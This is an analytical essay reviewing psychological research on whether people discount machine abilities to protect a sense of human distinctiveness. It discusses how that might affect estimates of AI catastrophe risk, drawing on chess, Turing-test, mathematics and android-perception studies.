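# Discounting Machine Ability to Protect Human Distinctiveness, and Its Bearing on Low AI Catastrophe Estimates

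## The claim that people belittle machines to protect human distinctiveness

Human distinctiveness is the belief that humans as a group differ in valued ways from machines and animals. Some psychologists hold that robots and artificial intelligence (AI) threaten this belief, and that people respond by belittling what machines can do. If they are right, this habit could also lower people's estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe, because someone who belittles a machine's abilities may think it too weak to cause one.

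The songwriter Nick Cave gave an example of this behaviour in January 2023. A reader in New Zealand had asked ChatGPT, then about two months old, for a song in Cave's style. Cave replied in *Issue #218* (2023) of his newsletter, The Red Hand Files, that the song "sucks", that ChatGPT cannot create a genuine song, and that it is "destined to imitate".

Cave gave reasons for disliking the song, arguing that songs come out of suffering and that "data doesn't suffer". The chorus is also a string of stock opposites (sinner and saint, darkness and light), and a reader with no stake in the matter could easily have reached the same verdict. But Cave went on to call the song "a grotesque mockery of what it is to be human", which is a complaint about human standing more than about the lyrics. His letter can be both a reasoned judgment and a defence of humanity, and it doesn't show how much it is of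 each.

Cave allowed that ChatGPT might in time write a song indistinguishable on its surface from an original, but held that it would still be a replication. No improvement in the output could overturn that view, which makes it especially hard to classify. It might be a principled position about what a song is, like the one many people hold about perfect forgeries of paintings, or it might just happen to be safe from evidence. Cave did respond to evidence on a related question. In The Red Hand Files' *Issue #332* (July 2025), he reported that a friend's film, made by animating archive photographs with AI, had changed his mind "to some extent" about AI as an artistic tool, though he still objected to writers who hand their creative work to language models.

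Capability skepticism is doubt that AI has or will gain some ability, whether or not the doubt is well founded. Capability discounting is rating a machine's ability lower than the evidence supports. Cave was certainly a skeptic. Calling him a discounter would require knowing how good ChatGPT's songs were in January 2023, and saying that he discounted to protect human distinctiveness would also require knowing his motive.

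### Why similarity might feel like a threat

The psychological argument starts from social identity theory, which Tajfel and Turner (1979) developed to explain conflict between human groups. People draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, and they want that part to be favourable. Because they judge a group by comparing it with others, they want their own group to differ from the others for the better.

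The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which researchers sorted people into two groups on a trivial basis, sometimes openly at random, and asked them to divide money among anonymous members of both. People favoured their own group, though they had no quarrel with the other and nothing to gain for themselves. More surprisingly, they often accepted less money for their own group to widen its lead over the other.

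Tajfel and Turner also argued that people compare their group only with groups that seem comparable, and that the pressure to stand apart should grow as the other group becomes more comparable. They added that high-status groups feel this pressure too when their superior position starts to look insecure. Applied to AI, this would explain why a program that writes songs might trouble people's sense of being human while a tractor does not. The sense that a machine blurs the line between humans and machines is called distinctiveness threat. It differs from realistic threat, which is a perceived danger to jobs, safety or resources. *Intergroup threat and outgroup attitudes* (2006), a review of research on threats between groups, lists the two separately.

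The theory has weaker support among human groups than its popularity suggests. *Intergroup distinctiveness and differentiation* (2004) pooled 60 tests of the prediction that people whose group resembles another will push the two apart. Across all the tests, the effect did not differ significantly from zero. It did appear in measures of behaviour, but in measures of judgment the pattern reversed, with people drawing sharper distinctions between groups that were already more distinct. Rating a machine's ability is a judgment, so this result fits poorly with the claim that similarity makes people mark machines down. The same analysis found, however, that people who identified strongly with their group did react against similarity. If that carries over to machines, discounting should appear mainly among people for whom being human is an important part of their identity.

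### What people can do about it

A person who feels this threat can restore the difference in several ways. The most direct is to insist that the machine does the task badly, which can be called competence denial when it is a response to threat. A subtler way, found in Cave's letter, is to grant that the output may look right but call it imitation.

Other responses accept the machine's performance but change its significance. Tajfel and Turner called this social creativity, and gave the example of children building huts. Groups with poorer materials could not build the best hut, so they tended to point to other things they had built around it. Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to machines in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*. Starting from an AI program's defeat of a human champion at the board game Go, they proposed that people compensate for such a loss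 by valuing other human attributes more. People can also place less value on the skill that no longer sets them apart, or redefine it, as De Toffoli and Duede did in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* when they argued that a proof must give humans understanding.

Finally, people can oppose the technology. *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, by Gray, Yam and colleagues, describes machines as "agents of replacement" and gives the Luddites as an early case. These workers rioted and smashed industrial machines because they recognized that the machines could replace them.

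Of these responses, only denial, and sometimes the charge of imitation, lowers people's rating of the machine's ability. The Luddites did not underrate the machines, and someone who decides after a defeat at Go that kindness was always more important than Go may still judge accurately how well the program plays. Evidence that people get defensive about AI therefore does not by itself show that they underestimate it, and some will do the reverse. Tajfel and Turner cited studies in which losing groups raised their opinion of the winners, and they expected losers to accept the winner's superiority when the contest seemed fair.

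### Identity-protective reasoning and ordinary error

Social identity theory explains why people might want machines to be less able, but not how that wish shapes their beliefs. The argument's explanation for this comes from research on disputed risks, much of it by the legal scholar Dan Kahan.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, tried to explain why white men in the United States report less fear of various risks than women and minorities do. They proposed that people credit or dismiss alleged dangers according to whether doing so supports the kind of society they prefer. On this account, the difference comes from white men with hierarchical and individualistic values, who grow skeptical when someone calls an activity central to their identity harmful. The results of a study of 1,800 people were consistent with this explanation. Identity-protective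 reasoning, in the broader sense used here, means weighing evidence in a way that protects a belief that supports one's group or self-image.

Unlike motivated error, ordinary error in reading a table of figures doesn't depend on the subject, and people make less of it as their skill improves. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues tested for this difference in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results and asked what it showed. For some people the table concerned a skin cream, and for others a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The numbers were chosen so that the obvious shortcuts led to the wrong answer. With the skin cream, people who were good with numbers did much better. With the handgun ban, answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among those best with numbers, who seemed to use their skill selectively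 to reach the answer that suited their politics.

That last result is in some doubt. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, found no such link in a large probability sample of Americans. People may still reason in ways that protect their identity, but we can't assume that clever people are the most biased. The direction of people's mistakes is a safer sign, since identity-protective errors should favour the answer that flatters the group. Such errors should also persist if Kahan (2017) is right, in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, that people resist correction when misinformation affirms their identity.

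Ordinary error is a serious rival explanation for why people discount AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts about their views and their knowledge of safety research. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems that outstrip their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 41% of those less familiar with the term. The less familiar group may not have encountered the relevant arguments, or people who are already worried about AI may be more likely to learn the terminology. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, but neither requires a desire to protect human distinctiveness.

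Kahan's idea is also hard to extend from politics to humanity as a whole. In his account, the pressure comes from other people. Being wrong about climate change does an individual no harm, because one person's belief does not alter the climate, but disagreeing with the group may lose that person friends and standing. Kahan and his co-authors stressed that the necessary conditions are rare and that very few factual questions become signs of group membership. Everyone belongs to the human group, and it is hard to see who would shun a person for admitting that a program plays good chess. The mechanism seems more plausible inside a profession, say among illustrators whose colleagues treat praise of AI images as disloyal. For humanity at large, the pressure would have to come from a person's own self-image, which Kahan's studies of political groups do not test.

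Researchers sometimes infer this motive from correlations. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) found that people who believed more strongly in human uniqueness were less willing to use generative AI, and interpreted this as "a motivated effort" to preserve human superiority. That may be right, but someone who had tried the tools and found them poor would also conclude that humans are hard to replace and decline to use them.

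### Three links, and a prediction that runs the other way

The full argument from human distinctiveness to low estimates of AI catastrophe is a chain of three links, and each needs its own evidence.

1. AI threatens people's sense of human distinctiveness. To show this, researchers need to vary how humanlike or able a machine appears and measure whether people feel the line blurring, separately from any worry about jobs or safety.
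2. The threat makes people discount machine ability. Here the machine's actual performance has to stay fixed while the threat varies, and there has to be some independent measure of that performance. Dislike of the machine, or refusal to use it, is not enough.
3. The discount lowers people's catastrophe estimates. This requires changing what people believe about AI's abilities and seeing whether their estimates follow.

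No study appears to have tested all three in the same people, so any link between them could fail. In particular, a low estimate of risk need not depend on doubting machine ability. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI. On existential risk, the optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. One of the optimists, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argued that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that these assistants will filter out the attack. His argument for low risk depends on machines being very capable. Koçak and colleagues also warn that the reasons people state may not be the ones that moved them, so a transcript can show how someone publicly justifies an estimate without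 revealing the motive behind it.

The threat to human distinctiveness could also push catastrophe estimates up, because people who feel that machines are encroaching on humanity may find it easier to imagine machines destroying it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 people in which describing an AI as autonomous, meaning able to govern itself, made AI seem more threatening. It also cites earlier work in which describing a robot as autonomous raised the perceived threat to both human uniqueness and safety, along with support for halting robotics research. Experiments with pictures of very humanlike robots provide similar evidence. These findings don't prove that a threat to distinctiveness inflates fear, since a machine that governs itself may well be more dangerous, and people may be responding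 to that. But they fit the prediction that the threat raises estimates at least as well as the prediction that it lowers them. Cave's letter fits both predictions, since in the same paragraph he dismissed the song and wondered whether AI was leading to "our total destruction".

A theory that predicts both lower and higher estimates risks fitting any result. It is testable only if its supporters say in advance who will give lower estimates and who will give higher ones. The obvious proposal is that people who respond by denying the machine's ability will give lower estimates, while those who respond by opposing the technology will give higher ones. These effects could cancel out in a large sample, so researchers could conclude very little from an unchanged average.

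### Why nobody can score a catastrophe estimate in time

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster by a given date. People in the field often call it "p(doom)". Some definitions include a permanent loss of human control, while others count only mass death, and the dates range from a few years ahead to the end of the century or beyond. Comparing two people's numbers may therefore not show whether they disagree.

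Experience corrects bias in most forecasts. A weather forecaster who says "10% chance of rain" on a hundred days and sees rain on thirty of them learns that the forecasts are too low. A catastrophe estimate can't be checked this way because it concerns a single event that has never happened. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If there is no catastrophe by then, the first person had given that outcome a probability of 99% and the second 90%. The ratio is 1.1, so seventy-odd years of waiting yields almost no evidence about who was right. Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule that squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1), the first person gets 0.0001 and the second 0.01, where lower is better. The lower estimate therefore scores better in every future without a catastrophe, even if the danger was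 large and humanity was lucky. A catastrophe would favour the second person's estimate by ten to one, but that evidence would come too late to use.

Events will not correct a person whose estimate of AI catastrophe risk is too low because of identity-protective reasoning, or one whose estimate is too high because of fear. Kahan's point about climate beliefs also applies here, in that almost no one suffers personally for holding a mistaken estimate.

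A catastrophe estimate usually combines a view of how capable AI will become with a view of what capable AI would do. Capability forecasts are easier to check than the overall estimate because they can cover the near future. A person who discounts machine ability should consistently expect too little. A record of these errors could reveal the discount within a year or two, though it would not show why the person discounts machine ability or how much doing so lowers their catastrophe estimate.

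## Chess, conversation and mathematics: skills that lost standing once machines had them

People have been predicting what machines will never do since the first computers, so we already have a partial record of their mistakes. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered some early predictions in the paper that introduced the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and proposed asking instead whether a machine could do well at the game.

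Turing described a "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so people had better hope and believe that they are impossible. People seldom put it so openly, he wrote, but it affects most of those who think about the subject, because they like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected the feeling to be especially strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't try to refute the objection, and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

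Turing treated what he called "arguments from various disabilities" differently. These arguments accept what machines have already done but insist that no machine will ever do some further thing, such as have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. Turing attributed them mostly to experience rather than wishful thinking. People had seen thousands of machines, each ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and had reasonably but wrongly concluded from too small a sample that all machines must be like that. He also noticed that explaining how a machine could do one of these things makes little impression, because people think that the method, whatever it is, "is really rather base".

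### The AI effect

Turing's last remark comes close to what people now call the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. In about 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler put it this way, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." The psychologists Santoro and Monin use the term "AI effect" for a different finding, about which traits people call essentially human after reading about AI.

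Most people misquote Tesler as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, and he explained in his *CV* how this differs from what he said. The misquotation is about the name of a research field. Speech recognition and the reading of printed text both began as AI problems and became ordinary software. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that the field's successes become part of other fields, while AI researchers keep only the problems they haven't solved. This can happen without anyone's pride being involved. When AI had a poor reputation, researchers also had good reason to call their work something else. Tesler's own sentence is about people. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other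 than intelligence.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks offered another explanation in 2002, observing that once people understand how a system works, they regard it as just computation. If this is why skills lose standing, even skills in which no human takes pride should lose it. Language models fit this explanation badly, since people call them mere statistics although nobody can yet explain in detail how one arrives at a proof.

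The AI effect, like deciding that kindness matters more than Go, can leave people's rating of the machine unchanged. It leads to capability discounting only if they apply the same judgment to the next machine and expect too little of it.

### Chess

Two well-known forecasts about chess were wrong in opposite directions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent, in which case it might get bored and ask to talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalled finding Hofstadter's prediction far-fetched even then.

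IBM built Deep Blue only to play chess. When it played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, it could evaluate about 100 million positions a second. Even at that speed it could not search every possible game, so it also relied on rules for judging positions and abandoning unpromising lines. Deep Blue won the first game but lost the match. Chabris reports in *Brave New Chess World* that an improved version won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5.

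Hofstadter had changed his mind before the 1997 defeat. A New York Times report from February 1996, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, quotes him as saying "I used to think chess required thought" and that he now realised it didn't. He said a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, much as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings. His book had treated chess as a creative pursuit on a level with music and literature, but he now placed it below them because, he said, they require a soul. He added that he would feel it was "a terrible thing" if a computer produced music or literature of artistic quality.

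Others interviewed for the same report disagreed about Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle called it a "hunk of junk" and said chess was mathematically trivial, since nothing is hidden from the players and every position has a best move. Simon said that Deep Blue was thinking, because it knew which possibilities to discard, though he conceded that he had not expected sheer speed to matter so much. Kasparov had the most to lose, yet he raised his opinion of the machine. In the first game it offered a pawn, a move he thought a computer would never make. *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* describes this as his first glimpse of artificial intelligence.

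After the rematch, the AI researcher Drew McDermott admitted that he had told his students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) also observed that many people were rushing to explain that Deep Blue was not intelligent and that its victory had no bearing on the future of AI. He used the flying comparison differently, arguing that refusing to call what Deep Blue does thinking is like refusing to call what an aeroplane does flying. Afflictor's repost of part of his article, *Saying That Deep Blue Doesn’t Really Think Is Like Saying An Airplane*, takes its title from this argument. McDermott and Hofstadter agreed that the computer had reached the result by a different method, but disagreed about whether "thinking" refers to the method or the result, which a chess game could not settle.

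Several writers suspected that fear shaped how people reacted to chess computers. A March 1996 newspaper column, republished by Science Musings (1996), said that the relief at Kasparov's first victory hid an unspoken worry that human minds and Deep Blue are more alike than people like to admit. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the accusation more carefully ten years after the rematch, in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007). He argued that nobody knows how Kasparov's brain finds a move, but that it too must search through possibilities and discard most of them. People who insisted that Kasparov played in an entirely different way therefore had no evidence for their claim, and Dennett asked whether wishful thinking or fear had led them to it.

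His best evidence is a New York Times editorial from the week of the rematch. It proposed that creativity, intuition or even the ability to be intimidated by Deep Blue might set humans apart, and said "it is nice to think that they are" beyond machines. The editorial was open about wanting this to be true, but it also said that nobody knew whether it was. That was accurate in 1997, so the wish doesn't seem to have distorted the estimate in this case.

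### Why chess deserved its demotion

A much simpler explanation for why chess lost standing is that people learned something about chess. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* compared Deep Blue with a pocket calculator. A person can't do arithmetic without using their mind, but people who see a calculator do it conclude that arithmetic doesn't need a mind, not that the calculator has one.

The reasoning can be made exact. How strongly a win at chess points to general intelligence depends on a ratio of two probabilities:

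P(wins at chess, given general intelligence) ÷ P(wins at chess, given no general intelligence)

Hofstadter's 1979 forecast implied that a program without general intelligence had almost no chance of becoming chess champion, so a champion program would almost certainly be generally intelligent. Then Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. The chance of winning without general intelligence turned out to be high for a machine designed to play chess, so the likelihood ratio fell to around one or below, and winning at chess stopped being evidence of general intelligence. Anyone who had shared Hofstadter's view in 1979 would have been reasoning badly if they still gave chess the same standing after 1997. The people who said that Deep Blue's win was weak evidence about the future of AI also look fairly sound in retrospect, since the systems now proving theorems are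 language models and did not grow out of its chess program.

Hofstadter had put chess, music and literature in the same class, so his mistake about what chess required was a reason to be less sure about the other two. Someone protecting human distinctiveness would instead drop chess from the list and defend the rest as firmly as before. Hofstadter partly revised his views and partly defended them. He allowed that a machine might one day learn from experience and have feelings, but he also claimed that music needs a soul, and nothing about Deep Blue supported that.

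### Conversation

Turing set a standard for conversation before machines could meet it. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

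The first convincing pass came about 25 years later than Turing had predicted. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, and published their hypotheses before collecting the data. In each round, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was human. They tested three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They told each language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games, they also told two of the models to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games and writes short, slangy messages without full stops.

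| System | Interrogator took it for the human | Interrogator was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with character | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, with character | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1, no character | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% | 79% |

The first four rows meet Turing's 70% standard. Jones and Bergen applied a harder one, under which a model passes only if interrogators do no better than guessing. Only the two models given a character passed it in both groups of participants. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than they chose the actual human.

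After announcing the pass, Jones and Bergen argued that the test measures how humanlike a system is and does not directly measure intelligence. Their results support this, though the timing looks suspicious. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system, and some interrogators judged ELIZA human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Telling GPT-4.5 to write like a teenager doubled its score without making it more intelligent. The conversations were also short, with a median of eight messages. Similar objections also predate the pass. Critics had been saying since the 1960s that human judges are too easy to fool, and those who call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together without understanding them, had already rejected fluent conversation as evidence.

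The interrogators' tactics may be better evidence of changing standards. Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic, but interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. In 61% they made small talk, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour and experiences. Jones and Bergen suggest that computers have become so good at logic and numbers that people now see social intelligence as the hardest human trait to imitate. But the interrogators also had a practical reason to avoid hard sums, which are useless for finding the human when the machine will get them right. One of the best clues that a witness was human was that they didn't know something. The interrogators' choice of questions therefore doesn't show that they thought any less of arithmetic, as they would under the AI effect.

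### Mathematics

Research mathematics is a better place to look for the defensive response. Turing expected intellectuals to feel it most, and mathematicians prize reasoning and make their living by it. They also had very little time to adjust.

In April 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI was good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit", but warned that its scattered successes came alongside many unreported failures. Evidence in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) supported him at the time. The AI system AlphaEvolve had tried 67 problems and slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* likewise described the problems that language models had recently helped to solve as minor.

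On May 20 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. In August the mathematician Trefor Bazett was still reassuring students who feared that AI would replace human researchers, telling them that "we're not close to that yet". The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, which quoted him, reported that the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems were as far out of reach for AI as for humans.

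On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems across most areas of mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model solved 63% of these problems completely and special cases of another 27%, and 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it failed on roughly nine in ten. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about prime numbers. The Lean proof is 17 million lines long (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

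Within days of the October release, the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts had gathered signed responses from mathematicians in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found one of his own favourite tricks in two of the solutions, which he called deeply creative, and warned colleagues against defensively narrowing their focus to what they see as human qualities in mathematics. Xiaolei Wu saw almost all the major open problems in the field in the group theory section. Wu wrote that later that day some people were "still claiming" that the problems solved in their own fields were not so important.

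Wu's remark comes closest to documenting the AI effect, though it is a second-hand report about unnamed people. People who sign a public statement may also be less willing to dismiss a machine-checked proof than they would be in private. The claim itself can still be tested. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong contributor djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, which should mostly reflect what mathematicians cared about before AI could solve any of them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been solved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. Some of the results may well be minor, but "not so important" is wrong as a general description.

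Another deflating claim, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, was a reasonable guess in the summer but no longer fitted the results by December. A single counterexample refutes a conjecture, and a machine might find one by searching, whereas a general proof has to cover every case. The May result was a counterexample, and *The Dark Night of Mathematics* (Hampshire, 2026) described a run of them in July. But among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. The two counts probably overlap, so they don't independently confirm each other, but neither supports the claim.

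The most serious reservation is that mathematics exists to give people understanding. Nicholas Williams wrote in Proofs and Prompts that human understanding must always be the end goal, and De Toffoli and Duede judged the Riemann proof by the same standard. The mathematician William Thurston, who died in 2012, said that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves, so the standard was not invented in response to AI. Bessis (2026) opened *The fall of the theorem economy* with Thurston's line in April, before the big results arrived.

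There is some evidence that AI explains its mathematics less fully than people do. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared published AI accounts of 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. The AI accounts put more emphasis on settling the problem and connecting distant fields, while the human papers gave much more space to explaining methods, stating limits and raising new questions. The study compared ways of writing, though, and a model might explain itself better if asked.

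Mathematics, however, has not usually rewarded people by Thurston's standard. Hampshire pointed out that mathematicians may also teach and review papers, but that their employers expect theorems. If departments gave jobs and prizes for hard proofs that few people could follow, and understanding became the measure only when machines began to produce such proofs, then an old standard is only now being enforced. Qi Guo, a mathematician in Beijing, proposes enforcing something like it openly in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026). Guo would subtract from a paper's human credit every component that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did the work by hand. This nearly turns Tesler's sentence into a rule, but it lowers the credit that people receive and leaves the machine's rating unchanged.

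Many of the angriest responses did not belittle the results. Henry Wilton named problems on OpenAI's list that he cared about, said there were at least ten more, and accused the company of washing away the structures of his profession for money. His complaint makes sense only if the problems matter. A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) replied in *The Mathocalypse* that open problems are there for anyone to solve. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on one of them, the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the AI's proof "horribly written" and alien, but thought there was a lot to learn from it.

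It was hard to deny outright that AI could do mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. People could only argue about what the achievement was worth or whether OpenAI should have published it. Chess was similar, since nobody could dispute the score. There is no such check for a song in the style of Nick Cave or a forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2040, so machine ability is easier to deny in both cases.

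Mathematicians underestimated how fast the machines would improve, but so did people who were expecting a breakthrough. Wu had expected it about a year later than it came. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* supposed in August that a successor to OpenAI's latest model would prove the Riemann hypothesis "next year", and the proof came in November. If enthusiasts and skeptics both expected too little, the likelier cause is that progress was unusually fast and hard to foresee.

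### Telling learning from defence

An obvious way to tell sound learning from the defence of human distinctiveness is to ask whether the person stated the standard before the machine met it. Turing's 70% figure and Thurston's remark about understanding both pass this test. Calling problems "not so important" fails it if the same people called them important a year earlier.

Judging people only by when they adopted their standards sometimes gives the wrong answer. Searle had long held that human intelligence requires consciousness, so he did not move the goalposts for Deep Blue, but no performance at chess or anything else could have satisfied him. Turing suspected that people with their heads in the sand would not be interested in any criteria. An early standard is therefore informative only if a machine could conceivably meet it. Hofstadter lowered the standing of chess only after computers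 had become good at it, but he was right to lower it, even though the timing looks bad.

Hofstadter was justified because he had learned that a machine with no other abilities could do the task. A second question, then, is whether a machine's success reveals something like this about the task, and here mathematics differs from chess. The proofs of 2026 came from language models of the same general kind that write software and hold conversations. Their success doesn't show that a narrow device can do research mathematics, so anyone who now says that proving theorems never took much intelligence lacks the evidence Hofstadter had. Another question is whether people hold humans to the same standard. A mathematician who dismisses a machine's proof as unenlightening should think equally little of an unenlightening proof by a colleague.

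The best evidence would come from people who say which skills matter before machines have them, and a few already have. In August Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that its model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. In October Williams named choosing good conjectures as part of what mathematicians do beyond solving problems. If a general-purpose model starts to do these things well and mathematicians then decide that choosing conjectures was never very important, they won't be able to say that the model's success taught them this.

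## Lifelike robots and the threat to human distinctiveness

Nobody measured how threatened Hofstadter or the mathematicians felt, so their remarks can only suggest a threat to human distinctiveness. Psychologists have tried to measure this threat in experiments, mostly with robots. Some of the first experiments studied robots' appearance rather than their abilities.

In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) used social identity theory to predict that people would worry most about robots that could pass for human. They compared such a robot to an impostor. Groups tend to react harshly to outsiders who pose as members, partly because impostors make it less clear who belongs. They argued that an android could likewise make it less clear who is human, even though it has no intention of passing as anyone.

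### Photographs of androids

In the first of their two studies, 182 Italian adults each looked at photographs of one robot. Some saw a plainly mechanical robot, such as a robotic snake. Others saw a humanoid, which had a roughly human shape but was obviously a machine, or an android, which copied a human body down to the skin. They then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements about the damage the robot might do:

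- it seems to lessen the value of human existence
- it could damage relations between people
- it could easily be used for evil, for instance to fool or harm people
- it "will soon control humans"

Ferrari and colleagues averaged the four answers into one score, although only the first statement is clearly about human identity and the last is close to what many people mean by an AI catastrophe. They acknowledged that the statements covered different fears, but reported that these fears were highly correlated and followed a similar pattern.

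The second study measured distinctiveness threat directly. Fifty-one psychology students, 49 of them women, rated all three kinds of robot on the damage statements and on three statements about the line between humans and machines. One of these was that this type of robot "blurs the boundaries between human beings and machines".

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Mechanical | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
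| Study 1: damage to humans | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Study 1: capacity for planning, self-control and similar | 2.50 | 2.89 | 3.17 |
| Study 2: blurs the human-machine line | 1.73 | 2.72 | 4.47 |
| Study 2: damage to humans | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |

Androids were rated the most damaging in both studies, but a score of 4 meant "neither agree or disagree". In the first study, every group on average rejected the idea that the robot would do damage, and the people who saw androids rejected it less firmly. In the second study, the average for androids was barely above the midpoint. Those students compared all three kinds of robot, which may have sharpened the contrast and made it easier to guess what the researchers expected.

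The threat statements also measure only whether a person thinks the line is blurring, not whether they mind, so someone who found androids delightful could agree with all three.

Participants credited androids with more capacity for planning and self-control than mechanical robots, and saw more danger in them. These results count against the idea that people protect human distinctiveness by belittling machines. If people did this, the participants should have rated androids as less able, or been less inclined to believe that androids would soon control humans. Ratings on another set of traits, which included competence, skill and accurate reasoning, didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of robot. The study can't show whether anyone's rating was too low, because nobody can tell from a photograph how able a robot is.

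Ferrari and colleagues also measured how highly the students in the second study thought of humanity, which made no difference to any of the results. This is a problem for a theory about protecting humanity's standing, since people who value humanity most should have the most to protect. But with only 51 students, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Thinking well of humanity also isn't quite the same as identifying with it.

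### What mediation analysis can establish

Ferrari and colleagues argued that androids seem dangerous because they blur the line between humans and machines. Their evidence was a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step, called the mediator. In its simplest form the calculation is:

total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Here *a* is how much the treatment changes the mediator, and *b* is how much the outcome changes with each extra point on the mediator among people who had the same treatment.

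In an experiment reported in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) told 175 people that robots such as ChatGPT have a great deal of agency, meaning the capacity to think and act, and told another 175 that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner have little. The high-agency text raised distinctiveness threat by 1.01 points on a seven-point scale and lowered ratings of how essential agency is to being human by 0.42 points. Each extra point of threat went with a fall of 0.08 in that rating, so the indirect effect through threat was 1.01 × −0.08, or about −0.08. The remaining −0.34 was the direct effect. By these figures, only about a fifth of the total effect passed through threat, although Xu and colleagues concluded that threat "accounted for" the effect.

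The mediation was also incomplete for the androids. Ferrari and colleagues used a different method, checking whether the type of robot mattered less once the analysis included the mediator. When they added distinctiveness threat, the test statistic for the type of robot fell from 55.5 to 14.8 but remained significant. Androids therefore seemed more damaging partly for reasons that the three statements about blurring did not capture. A test statistic doesn't measure the size of an effect, so the fall can't be used to calculate what share of the concern distinctiveness threat explained.

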